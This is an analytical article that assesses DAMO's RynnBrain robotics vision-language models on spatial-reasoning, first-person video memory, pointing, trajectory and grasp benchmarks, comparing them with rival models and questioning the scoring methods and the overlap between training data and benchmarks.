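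A trajectory question of this kind might show the coffee maker with its lid up, a gripper holding the handle and an arrow curving forwards and down, then ask what will happen if the gripper follows the arrow. The options might be that the lid closes, the lid comes off, the machine tips over or the gripper knocks the mug. The model has to identify the lid's hinge, follow the arrow in the right direction and infer that a hinged lid swings shut along a curve. It doesn't need the size of any object in centimetres.

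RynnBrain-8B scored 46.8 and Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 46.0, a difference of three questions, which is well within sampling error. The base model scored 44.8, so the extra training changed little, adding 2 points for DAMO and 1.2 for NVIDIA.

### The larger model against general-purpose models

Against the three closed general-purpose models, RynnBrain-30B-A3B has mixed results in the figures from Dang and colleagues.

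| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 74.5 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 65.8 |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.5 | 49.2 | 38.2 | 28.9 | 21.1 |
| MindCube | 63.4 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 39.0 |
| RoboSpatial | 70.0 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 40.9 | 55.4 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 43.0 |

RynnBrain has the highest score in this table on VSI-Bench and RoboSpatial, and Gemini 3 Pro has the highest on the other three. RoboBrain 2.0, a 32-billion-parameter robot model not in the table, scored higher than both on RoboSpatial, at 72.4. RynnBrain leads Gemini 3 Pro by 25.7 points on VSI-Bench and trails it by 24.2 on ERQA, a gap of 97 questions out of 400.

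RynnBrain's 30B model does little better than RynnBrain-8B on spatial reasoning overall. It scores higher on VSI-Bench and MindCube, slightly lower on MMSI-Bench and ERQA, and three points lower on RoboSpatial. This is less surprising than it looks, because the 30B model uses only about three billion parameters at a time.

The closed models' scores warrant some caution. DAMO marked GPT-5.2's ERQA score as its own reproduction, but not those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which presumably came from other teams. For *RynnBrain 1.1*, DAMO ran the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself and got 44.8 on ERQA, 15 points below the score it had listed for Sonnet 4.5. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the gap seems more likely to come from different settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering. Such differences could also account for some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

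### Why RynnBrain leads on VSI-Bench but not on ERQA

The simplest explanation for RynnBrain's spatial reasoning results is that it trained on similar questions. DAMO trained it on 2.5 million examples of spatial understanding, some from public sets such as VSI-590K and SenseNova-SI-800K. DAMO made others by reconstructing indoor videos in 3D, measuring distances, heights and positions in the reconstructions, and putting the results into templates. This produced 855,000 questions about video. Yang and colleagues built most of VSI-Bench in much the same way, so RynnBrain could benefit from this training without having seen any of the benchmark's questions.

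Practice also helps a model more on VSI-Bench than on ERQA, because VSI-Bench's questions are so repetitive. The MMSI-Bench paper counts 398 different words in VSI-Bench's 5,000 questions and 559 in the 113 ERQA questions that have several images. VSI-Bench has eight types of question, so a model that has learned to handle them is prepared for the whole benchmark, while ERQA's questions vary more in subject.

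Templates can't fully explain RynnBrain's gains, because it also improved on MMSI-Bench, where every question is different. Yang and colleagues had tested three spatially trained models on it and found almost no benefit. One gained 1.2 points over its base model, another gained 0.8 and the third lost 1.8. They suspected that training on a few templates doesn't carry over to freely written questions. RynnBrain-8B gained 10 points, which suggests that DAMO's larger and more varied training data taught it something general about geometry.

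The more important difference is probably the subject matter. MMSI-Bench and VSI-Bench are mainly about where things are, whereas many ERQA questions are about what will happen to them or what a robot should do next. These questions depend more on general knowledge and reasoning, which could explain why the large general models do comparatively well. DAMO's training data included 2.77 million examples about first-person tasks, so neglect of human activity isn't the explanation. Separate scores for ERQA's seven question types would help test this, but Dang and colleagues give only the total.

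The VSI-Bench score is good evidence that RynnBrain can estimate sizes and distances in an ordinary room, but it gives little reason to expect that the model will also be better at predicting what happens when a gripper pulls a handle.

### Scores since February 2026

DAMO's February results are out of date on most of these benchmarks. *RynnBrain 1.1*, dated 31 July 2026, reports new models and compares them with a wider range of competing models. The last column below gives the highest score in that comparison, regardless of model size.

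| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B, February | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | Highest in the July comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.0, RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.6 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 52.0, RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 92.1, SenseNova-SI1.5-8B |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 73.1, RynnBrain-8B |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 70.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

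MindCube scores have changed the most. DAMO's mid-sized model gained 30 points in less than six months, and SenseNova-SI1.5-8B, another model with special spatial training, is now close to the human score of 94.55. But SenseNova-SI1.5-8B scores only 38.3 on MMSI-Bench and 40.0 on ERQA, both below RynnBrain-8B's February scores. Evidently, a model can become very good at MindCube's puzzles and remain mediocre at other spatial questions.

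VSI-Bench has less room for improvement than MMSI-Bench. Its best score is four points below the human average, while the best model on MMSI-Bench is still 45 points behind people. Several models have scored close to the best on VSI-Bench. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 74.5 in February, and Molmo2-ER, with only five billion parameters, has since matched it.

On RoboSpatial, the older RynnBrain-8B has the best total, ahead of both successors shown here. The 9B model scored higher than the 8B on pointing (69.7 against 60.1), which measures how well a model finds the spot where a robot should put something, but lower on yes-or-no questions (68.0 against 80.0). Its total is lower because the yes-or-no questions count for more.

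Scores on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, have hardly changed at the smaller size, and even the 122B model is 16 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. It also scored below its base model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which got 62.0. DAMO's robotics training seems to have made the model worse at this test, unless different test settings explain the gap.

A few of the rivals' scores in the July report are suspiciously low. GPT 5.4 scores 10.4 on MindCube, where guessing would give about 32, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scores 9.2 on MMSI-Bench, where guessing would give 25. DAMO produced both figures itself. The scoring program probably failed to parse many of the models' answers, so neither figure is much use for judging RynnBrain 1.1's lead.

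The July comparison also leaves out Google's newer robot models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 2, so the highest scores in the table are not necessarily records.

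## Memory of events and questions about first-person video

Four of the 14 public benchmarks test knowledge of what happened, when and why. For example, a robot that stops making coffee to fetch a spoon needs to remember whether the pod is already in the machine. EgoTaskQA covers people's actions and their effects, and QAEgo4D requires finding one past moment in a long video. In EgoTextVQA, the model reads labels and signs to help the person wearing the camera. Open-X VQA takes its questions from recordings of robot arms at work.

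These benchmarks matter for the launch claim because DAMO made memory a selling point. Huanqiu's headline on the launch credited RynnBrain with giving robots "spatio-temporal memory" for the first time, and Dang and colleagues list this memory as one of two abilities that guided the training. They report mixed scores on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Difference | Qwen3-VL-8B |
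|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EgoTaskQA | 72.5 | 55.7 | 16.8 | 57.8 |
| Open-X VQA | 74.0 | 55.0 | 19.0 | 59.8 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 31.6 | 26.5 | 5.1 | 38.9 |
| QAEgo4D | 43.9 | 46.9 | −3.0 | 44.0 |

RynnBrain-8B scores far higher than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 on EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA, but lower on QAEgo4D. On EgoTextVQA, it scores well below the Qwen model that DAMO built it from.

### EgoTaskQA: actions and what-if questions

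Jia, Lei and colleagues built *EgoTaskQA* (2022) from LEMMA, a collection of first-person videos of people doing household tasks alone or in pairs. They cut the videos into about 2,000 clips of around 25 seconds, each with five actions on average. Paid annotators recorded the state of each object before and after the actions that changed it. A program then worked out which actions depended on which. For example, someone who hands over a cup from the microwave must first have taken it out.

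The program generated 368,000 questions from these records, and the team kept a balanced set of 40,000. The questions cover what happened, what caused it, what the person will do next, and what would have happened if the person had skipped a step.

One what-if question is whether the person could still change the shape of an apple if they had not washed "something". The model has to find the washing and the cutting in the video, identify what was washed, and determine whether the cutting depended on it. If the person washed a cup, they could still have cut the apple, so the answer is yes. The question uses "something" because naming the object would reveal too much. When the team put the object names back, every model they tested scored higher.

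A third of the questions are yes-or-no, the rest need a short answer, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. People scored 80, and always giving the most common answer in each category scored 15.4. The best model in the original tests scored 42.2, but a model given only the text of the questions, without the video, still scored 33.9, because many answers follow from general knowledge, such as that washing makes things clean and cutting changes their shape. Video helped little on the what-if questions, where this text-only model scored 41.3 and a similar model with access to the video scored 42.0.

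RynnBrain-8B scored 72.5, which is close to the human score and far above the 2022 results from guessing based on the text alone. But the smaller RynnBrain-2B did slightly better, at 73.9, which is odd for a test of reasoning. One possible reason is that both models learned the benchmark's style of question, since DAMO trained them on EgoTaskQA data. The benchmark also has a harder version, whose test questions refer to actions indirectly ("the action before..."), and Dang and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

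### Open-X VQA: questions from robot recordings

Open-X VQA comes from *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which used 176,000 recordings of people operating real robots by remote control. The recordings all come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that 35 laboratories contributed to. Besides camera images, most of the recordings include how far the gripper was open, and some include the force on it. A program can therefore work out the correct answers from the robot's sensors, without anyone labelling the images.

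For a question about whether a gripper pictured around a block has a stable grasp, the program looks for a moment when the gripper had closed past a set threshold and, if there was a force sensor, the force was high enough. Without the force check, a gripper that had closed on nothing could count as holding something. The model is given only the picture, not the sensor readings.

The full dataset, Robo2VLM-1, has 684,710 questions with five options each, so random guessing would score about 20%. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. In some questions, the program replaces the correct option with "None of the above" to catch models that pick whatever looks plausible.

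The best model in the original tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 41.3 when told to reason step by step. It correctly answered 90.5 per cent of questions about whether the robot could reach an object, but 18.8 per cent of those about the direction from the gripper to the object, slightly worse than guessing. People got only 60 per cent of the direction questions right, perhaps because a flat picture does not show enough depth.

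RynnBrain-8B's total of 74.0 is a large improvement on these results and 19 points higher than Cosmos-Reason2's. Without separate scores for each question type, readers can't tell whether RynnBrain learned to judge directions or just became very good at the easy questions. When Chen and colleagues trained an older model, LLaVA 1.6, on 50,000 of their questions, its accuracy on reachability rose from 29.3 to 80.2 per cent. DAMO also trained RynnBrain on Robo2VLM questions, so some of its lead over NVIDIA's model probably comes from familiarity with the templates.

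### EgoTextVQA: reading to help the wearer

*EgoTextVQA* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,064 questions whose answers depend on text in the scene, covering 1,507 videos. DAMO reports results only for the indoor part, which has 2,216 questions on 813 videos. These videos come from three-minute clips of activities such as cooking, shopping and playing games, filmed for Ego4D, a large public collection of first-person video.

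GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and nine university students corrected them and threw out about 70 per cent. Each question has a timestamp, and the model may use only the video before that point, as a live assistant would have to.

In one kitchen video, the person wearing the camera asks what to use to clean spills on the countertop. The reference answer is "Ecover dish soap". The question doesn't mention a label or a bottle, so the model has to work out that a cleaning product would help, find one in the video and read its name from moving footage.

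GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, grades the replies. The two figures are the percentage of replies it accepts and the average mark it gives out of 5. It might reject the reply "dish soap" because the brand is missing, but still give it a 3.

The second number, the average mark, shows how close the wrong answers are to the truth. In the original indoor tests, CogVLM2-Video and MiniCPM-V 2.6 had nearly the same accuracy, at 13.5 and 13.3 per cent, but their average marks were 1.4 and 0.8, so CogVLM2-Video's mistakes were closer to the truth. RynnBrain-8B scored 31.6/2.28, which is higher than Cosmos-Reason2's 26.5/1.96 and lower than Qwen3-VL-8B's 38.9/2.64 on both measures.

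People scored only 27.7/1.9 on a sample of the indoor questions. Zhou and colleagues blame hard-to-read text and gaps in people's knowledge, but some of the reference answers may also be at fault. The reference answer to a question about how to handle a piece of equipment is to keep a firm grip and use proper posture, which a person watching the video might easily not think to say. Beating the human score on this benchmark is therefore not very impressive.

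### Why training on text did not help

Dang and colleagues say RynnBrain "excels" at reading text in first-person video, among other things. EgoTextVQA is the only public benchmark in their tables that tests this directly, and DAMO's training lowered the model's score on it. RynnBrain-8B scores 7.3 points below its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. That is a difference of about 160 questions, far too large to be chance. DAMO ran the test on both models, so another laboratory's settings can't explain the gap.

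DAMO trained RynnBrain on about a million text-reading examples, some of them from Ego4D, which also supplied EgoTextVQA's indoor videos. But the examples differ from the benchmark in two ways that could matter.

One is the length of the videos. DAMO cut its training videos into clips of 3 to 15 seconds around the moments when text appeared, whereas the benchmark's videos come from three-minute clips. Training on short clips gives a model plenty of practice at reading text currently in view, but much less at finding the right label among many that appeared minutes earlier.

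Also, only 256,000 of the examples, about a quarter, are practical questions from the wearer's point of view like those in EgoTextVQA. Templates produced 722,000 examples, with tasks such as reading out a piece of text, finding when it appears or confirming that it is there. A model trained on this mixture could learn to copy out text when the wearer needs advice.

RynnBrain-8B has kept its general ability to read. It scores 96.2 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, against 96.4 for the base model, and it is slightly ahead on InfoVQA, which uses infographics. Its problem seems to be finding and using text in a moving scene. Dang and colleagues do not report retraining the model without the text-reading examples, which would show whether those examples caused the drop or only failed to prevent it.

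This may be a wider side effect of training for robots. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B is built on the same base model and scores 12.4 points below it, a bigger drop than RynnBrain's. In July DAMO added a second text-reading dataset to the training mix for *RynnBrain 1.1*.

### QAEgo4D: finding one past moment

QAEgo4D is the closest of the four to what people normally mean by memory. Bärmann and Waibel created it in *Where did I leave my keys?* (2022) by writing answers to existing questions about Ego4D videos, with the help of paid annotators. It has 14,513 questions on 1,325 videos, including 1,854 questions on 166 videos for testing.

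The question in the paper's title is typical, and its answer is "on the table". The videos average 8.3 minutes, but the annotators who wrote the answers saw only the part that Ego4D had already marked as containing the answer, plus five seconds on either side. These snippets averaged 19.5 seconds, so the evidence lasts about 9.5 seconds, or 2 per cent of an average video.

A model has to find that 2 per cent without help. If it receives 64 frames spread evenly over an 8.3-minute video, the frames are 7.8 seconds apart. An average piece of evidence would then appear in one or two frames, and a brief glimpse of the keys could fall between frames, where no reasoning could recover it. Dang and colleagues do not give the number of frames for this test in their evaluation chapter, although it could change the result considerably.

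The original scoring measured exact matches with the reference answer and, more loosely, shared wording. The best models of 2022 scored around 10 per cent on exact match, while a model with no video scored 9.0 by guessing answers like "kitchen" for the location of the stove. *Grounded Question-Answering in Long Egocentric Videos* (2023) introduced a multiple-choice version. DAMO doesn't specify which version it used, so it's unclear how good a score of 43.9 is.

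On QAEgo4D, Cosmos-Reason2 scored 46.9, three points more than RynnBrain-8B. If DAMO used all 1,854 test questions, that is a difference of about 56 questions. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in 15, assuming their mistakes are independent, so the result is only moderate evidence that NVIDIA's model is better at these questions. DAMO trained RynnBrain on QAEgo4D data, so NVIDIA's model was also at a disadvantage if it had no similar training.

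RynnBrain appears to have gained nothing from that training. RynnBrain-8B scores 43.9 and its base model 44.0. RynnBrain-2B also scores 43.9, and the 30B model and its base both score 47.3. Training on similar questions may have raised the scores on EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA, but it did not here. Perhaps the difficulty is in giving the model the right frames, which practice at answering questions would not fix.

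### The larger model

RynnBrain-30B-A3B has the same strengths and weaknesses. DAMO ran all the rival models in this table itself.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EgoTaskQA | 78.9 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-X VQA | 83.4 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 41.9 | 76.8 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 34.6 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 36.6 | 41.3 |
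| QAEgo4D | 47.3 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 47.3 |

RynnBrain has the lowest EgoTextVQA score of these five models, 15 points behind GPT-5.2. On Open-X VQA it is 27.4 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but most of that lead comes from the base model, which already scored 76.8 before DAMO's training. On EgoTaskQA, DAMO's training added 14.7 points and brought the model nearly to the human score.

### The claim of spatio-temporal memory

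The four benchmarks differ greatly in how much a model has to remember.

| Benchmark | What the model sees | Where the evidence is | RynnBrain-8B minus its base model |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Open-X VQA | Selected still images | In those images | +14.2 |
| EgoTaskQA | Clips of about 25 seconds | Spread over several actions | +14.7 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Up to three minutes | Often in one moment | −7.3 |
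| QAEgo4D | About eight minutes | In about 10 seconds | −0.1 |

Only QAEgo4D clearly requires recall across a long video. *EGOSTREAM* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of memory, supports that reading. It rewrote questions from some older collections so that they were explicitly about the past, but found the Ego4D questions suitable without changes.

EgoTextVQA requires some recall. *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of the benchmark's questions depend on a single moment, and uses one frame for each question. Zhou and colleagues found that several key frames worked better than one, especially indoors. Both can be true because the questions vary. The name of the dish soap is readable in one good frame, but answering "What card did my opponent play before I placed the red 9?" requires knowing the order of two events.

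EgoTaskQA also depends on the order of actions, but a few well-chosen frames could cover five actions in 25 seconds. Open-X VQA needs no long-term memory because the program has already selected the relevant images.

RynnBrain's big gains are therefore all on still images and short clips, and it gained nothing on the two benchmarks with longer videos. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that video length is the cause, particularly when one of them also tests reading. But they don't support the idea that DAMO's training improved memory over several minutes.

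Even a good score on such benchmarks can overstate a model's memory. Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025) found in *Omnia de EgoTempo* that leading models did remarkably well on existing first-person video benchmarks when given only the text or a single frame. Testing RynnBrain this way would show how much of its EgoTaskQA score depends on following events, but Dang and colleagues do not report such a test.

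Bärmann and Waibel distinguish answering questions about a video from remembering it. When answering questions about a video, a model can keep the whole video and search it after receiving the question. When remembering, it must reduce the video to a record of fixed size before receiving the question, then answer from that record alone. A person asked in the evening about their keys has to rely on memory in this sense, and so does a robot that works all day and can't store everything it sees.

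RynnBrain has no separate store of this kind. It receives evenly spaced frames, each labelled with its time in the video, and can refer to any of them when it answers. If the number of frames were fixed, the gaps between them would grow with the length of the video. Using 64 frames put them 7.8 seconds apart in an eight-minute video, but would put them seven and a half minutes apart over an eight-hour day, so they could miss whole tasks, such as making coffee.

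Other researchers build the record as the video comes in. *Retrieval-Augmented Online Textual Memory for Episodic Memory Video Question Answering* (2026) describes systems that convert each clip to text, then search the text when a question arrives. Dang and colleagues seem to expect something similar for robots, since they list "memory modules" as a part of future systems separate from a "brain" such as RynnBrain.

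In DAMO's launch example, a robot leaves one job and later resumes it, which may not require memory of video. The RynnBrain-Plan models keep a running dialogue of the steps so far, and versions that DAMO trained without that history scored zero on every hard planning task. A robot with such a log could check whether it had put the pod in the coffee maker without looking back at old frames.

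## Pointing, movement paths and grasps

The remaining five of the 14 public embodied benchmarks test skills such as locating the part of an object to act on. A robot that remembers putting the pod in the coffee maker still has to find the lid's handle before it can close the lid.

RynnBrain-8B scored higher than Cosmos-Reason2-8B on all five benchmarks in tests by Dang and colleagues, but two of the differences are tiny. DAMO produced all the Cosmos-Reason2 scores itself.

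| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Difference | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 33.1 | 26.1 | 53.4 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | 44.7 | 37.1 | 7.6 | 37.0 |
| ShareRobot-Trajectory (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Cornell-Grasp | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 21.2 |
| VMRD-Grasp | 14.1 | 13.7 | 0.4 | 7.1 |

### Why a robot needs coordinates

DAMO's planning model adds a box around the object and a point where the gripper should touch it to its instructions. These coordinates make it much easier for the VLA that moves the arm to find the right object. "Pick up the mug" is enough if there is only one mug on the table, but with three identical mugs, the planning model would otherwise have to describe the right one, and the VLA would have to work out which mug the description fits.

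Dang and colleagues also tried a system in which Gemini wrote plans in words alone and π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, carried them out. They report that the system often made mistakes in grasping and placing when several objects looked the same or the placement had to be precise. But they give no figures, and both the planner and the VLA differed from DAMO's, so it isn't clear how much the coordinates helped.

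The robot also has to convert a point in the image into a position in the room. Suppose the model answers (750, 500) for an image 1,920 pixels wide, which is 480 pixels to the right of the middle. If a depth camera measures 0.8 metres to that point and the lens has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the target is 0.8 × 480 ÷ 1,000 = 0.38 metres to the right of the camera's central axis. An error of 10 units in the model's answer would shift the target by about 1.5 centimetres, which could be enough to miss a narrow handle.

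Zhou, An and colleagues introduced RefSpatial-Bench in *RoboRefer*, along with a pointing model of the same name. They argue that points suit robots better than boxes, partly because a box around a half-hidden mug also includes whatever is in front of it. In simulation, a robot system using RoboRefer's points succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for an earlier system that relied on other models to find objects. This is weak evidence for points over boxes, because RoboRefer may just have been better at finding the objects.

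### RefSpatial-Bench: following a long description

The benchmark has 200 photographs of cluttered real scenes. In half of them the model has to find an object, and in the other half a free space to put something. More than 70 per cent of the instructions require several steps of reasoning, and some require five. People marked the correct region in each photograph, and points inside it count as correct.

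One instruction of this kind is to place a piece of sushi "between the plate nearest to me and the soy sauce dish". The model has to find the nearest plate, then the dish, then the free space between them. Suppose the nearest plate is centred at (350, 800), another plate is further back at (300, 400), and the dish is at (650, 750). The correct region runs from 450 to 550 horizontally and from 730 to 820 vertically. An answer of (500, 775) is inside it and gets full marks. A model that picked the wrong plate might answer (475, 575), which is halfway between that plate and the dish but scores zero because it is outside the correct region.

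Instructions with more steps give a model more chances to make a mistake. The two-billion-parameter version of RoboRefer found the right object 67 per cent of the time on one-step instructions, 44 per cent on two-step ones and 36 per cent on three-step ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 47.0 on finding objects but only 24.2 on finding free space. Zhou and colleagues note that it handled colours and positions in the picture well but did poorly with distance, for example when finding the second-farthest object.

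RynnBrain-8B's 59.2 is therefore a good score, and its 26.1-point lead over NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 is far too large to be chance. But most of that lead comes from Cosmos-Reason2 scoring 20.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model both were built on. RynnBrain scores only 5.8 points above the base model. With 200 pictures, two equally good models would differ by at least 5.8 points about one time in four, assuming their mistakes are independent. The gain is modest given that DAMO's training data included RefSpatial, the large training set that Zhou and colleagues built alongside the benchmark.

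Scores on this test have risen quickly since then. The July report, *RynnBrain 1.1*, gives 67.2 for DAMO's new 9B model and 79.1 for its 122B model. It also lists 48.5 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is 10.7 points below the older RynnBrain-8B.

### ShareRobot-Affordance: where to take hold

In this benchmark, an affordance is the part of an object that a hand would touch. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the ShareRobot dataset for *RoboBrain* from Open X-Embodiment, the same collection of robot recordings that supplied the pictures for Open-X VQA. They kept 51,403 recordings with clear pictures, successful tasks and a full view of the object and the gripper. They marked affordances with boxes on 6,522 images and set aside 522 for testing.

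The model receives one image and an instruction, such as to pick up a teapot, and must give the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box. Suppose the correct box around the handle has corners at (600, 300) and (700, 500). The model outputs (620, 320) and (720, 520), which is a box of the right size but slightly too far right and too low. The two boxes share 14,400 square units and together cover 25,600, so the overlap is 14,400 divided by 25,600, or about 0.56.

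Ji and colleagues score affordances by average precision, which combines results at several overlap thresholds. The teapot answer would be correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.6. If the model drew a box around the whole teapot, from (300, 250) to (700, 550), the overlap would be only 0.17. A model can therefore find every object and still score badly if it doesn't identify which part to hold.

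DAMO may have scored the test differently. In its prompt, DAMO tells the model to give the location of "the point", although the dataset's answers are boxes. The question itself may include a request for a box, but Dang and colleagues don't give its full wording. RynnBrain's 44.7 is also not comparable with the 27.1 that Ji and colleagues report for their own model's affordance predictions, because that score is from AGD20K, a different set of images.

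RynnBrain-8B's 7.6-point lead over Cosmos-Reason2 comes almost entirely from DAMO's training. Cosmos-Reason2 scores 0.1 points above the shared base model, while RynnBrain scores 7.7 above it.

### ShareRobot-Trajectory: the path of the gripper

For this part of ShareRobot, annotators marked the gripper's path on 6,870 images, using at least three points per path. The test set has 870 images. The model receives an image and an instruction for a short movement, and returns an ordered list of points. The score is the discrete Fréchet distance, in effect the largest gap between the predicted and annotated paths.

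In an example from Dang and colleagues, RynnBrain-CoP-8B responds to an instruction to move black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack with the path (258, 404), (306, 354), (413, 406), (501, 465). Vertical coordinates increase downwards, so the chopsticks first move up and to the right, then down towards the rack.

Suppose the correct path had the same start and end but rose higher in the middle, through (306, 300) and (413, 350). The largest gap would be 56 units, or 0.056 of the picture. If the model drew a path of the right shape but 350 units too far to the right, the distance would be 0.35, the same as RynnBrain-8B's average. An average error of about a third of the picture is too large for a robot to follow the path without checking it.

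The difference between RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos-Reason2 is 0.01, or one hundredth of the picture's width, and rounding alone could account for much of it. DAMO's smallest model, RynnBrain-2B, did slightly better than both, at 0.34. Dang and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness on the ShareRobot tests because they had found that this could improve performance. That randomness could easily change a score by more than 0.01.

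DAMO trained RynnBrain on 560,000 examples of movement paths, yet RynnBrain-8B improved on its base model by only 0.02. One possible reason is that the predicted and reference paths start in different places. In the chopsticks example, RynnBrain-CoP's reasoning places the start of the path at the object, whereas ShareRobot records the movement of the gripper, which may start some way from the object. The Fréchet distance always matches the two starting points, so the error is at least the distance between them, however good the rest of the path is.

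Ji and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they added the gripper's starting coordinates to their model's training, its distance fell from 0.191 to 0.176, and they observed that this corrected a shift between the predicted path and the gripper. Further changes, including special markers for the start and end, lowered it to 0.109. Their model was trained specifically for this task, so its score isn't directly comparable with RynnBrain's, but it shows that errors can be much smaller than 0.35.

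### Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp: the grasp rectangle

Cornell-Grasp uses photographs of single household objects, and VMRD-Grasp uses scenes in which several objects overlap. The model has to give a tilted rectangle, in which two opposite sides show where the gripper's fingers go and the distance between those sides shows how far the gripper opens.

Suppose a pen lies horizontally across a square picture. A good grasp has one gripper finger above the pen and one below it. The reference rectangle has corners at (470, 440), (530, 440), (530, 560) and (470, 560), so each finger is 60 units wide and the gripper opens to 120 units. The usual test requires the predicted rectangle to have an overlap above 0.25 with the reference and an angle within 30 degrees of it.

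| Model's answer | Overlap | Angle error | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Same rectangle, 25 units further along the pen | 0.41 | 0° | Correct |
| Same rectangle, 40 units further along the pen | 0.20 | 0° | Wrong |
| Same centre, turned by a quarter | 0.33 | 90° | Wrong |

The test needs an angle limit to rule out grasps like the last answer, where the overlap is high enough but the fingers would close along the pen instead of across it. The second answer fails even though a gripper 40 units further along might lift the pen just as well. Benchmarks can reduce this problem by giving several reference rectangles for each object and accepting a match with any of them.

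DAMO's prompt contains the question "How should the robot grasp the object?" and requires four corners on the 0 to 1000 scale. This scale distorts angles unless the picture is square. In a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a 45-degree angle becomes 53 degrees, so the scoring program has to convert the corners back to pixels before it measures the angle.

Both benchmarks use the same prompt, which doesn't name an object. That is fine for Cornell-Grasp, but a VMRD picture contains several objects. The wording doesn't matter if DAMO's program accepted a good grasp on any of them, but if it required one particular object, a model could lose marks for choosing another, which might partly explain why VMRD scores are so low.

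### Did DAMO use the usual grasp test?

DAMO hasn't published enough detail to show how it scored the older model's grasps. The best clue is that *RynnBrain 1.1* objects to measuring overlap with "a single reference rectangle". This suggests that DAMO used overlap for the older model, but the report doesn't give a threshold or an angle limit. If DAMO compared each answer with only one rectangle, its test was stricter than one that accepts a match with any of several.

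Some rivals' scores on Cornell-Grasp are low enough to be questionable, because even a model with no training in grasping should sometimes place a rectangle correctly on a single object in plain view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both sizes of Pelican-VL scored 0.0, as did the 7B model of RoboBrain 2.0. The 32B RoboBrain model scored 0.3, and MiMo-Embodied scored 0.2.

A more likely cause is the format of the answers. DAMO's prompt asks for the corners between special tags, and a program that searches for these tags might miss a sensible answer without them. A model that gave positions in pixels instead of on the 0 to 1000 scale would also fail nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this explanation, since it scored 0 on Cornell but 4.8 on the more cluttered VMRD pictures. Dang and colleagues don't report how many replies their program could read.

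Some general-purpose models did score well above zero on Cornell-Grasp, though. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.2 before any of DAMO's training, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 33.2. Cosmos-Reason2 is also a more informative comparison than the zero-scoring models, because its scores of 18.1 and 13.7 show that DAMO's program could read at least a fair number of its answers. RynnBrain-8B is clearly ahead of Cosmos-Reason2 on Cornell-Grasp and about level with it on VMRD-Grasp.

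DAMO's training included at least a million grasp examples from Grasp-Anything, a dataset built with the help of other AI models, but it raised the 8B model's score by only 5.4 points on Cornell-Grasp and 7.0 on VMRD-Grasp. Cosmos-Reason2 gained 6.6 points on VMRD-Grasp but lost 3.1 on Cornell-Grasp.

### The larger models

RynnBrain-30B-A3B has the best scores on both grasp tests, but other models beat it on the remaining three.

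| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | RoboBrain 2.0 32B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | 43.2 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| ShareRobot-Trajectory (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Cornell-Grasp | 33.6 | 33.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| VMRD-Grasp | 14.5 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads RynnBrain by 6.3 points on RefSpatial-Bench, but that gap is only about 13 of the 200 pictures and could be chance. Although Google didn't build it specifically for robots, Gemini 3 Pro is also slightly better at predicting paths and nearly equal to RynnBrain on Cornell-Grasp. However, it trails RynnBrain by 16.3 points on ShareRobot-Affordance.

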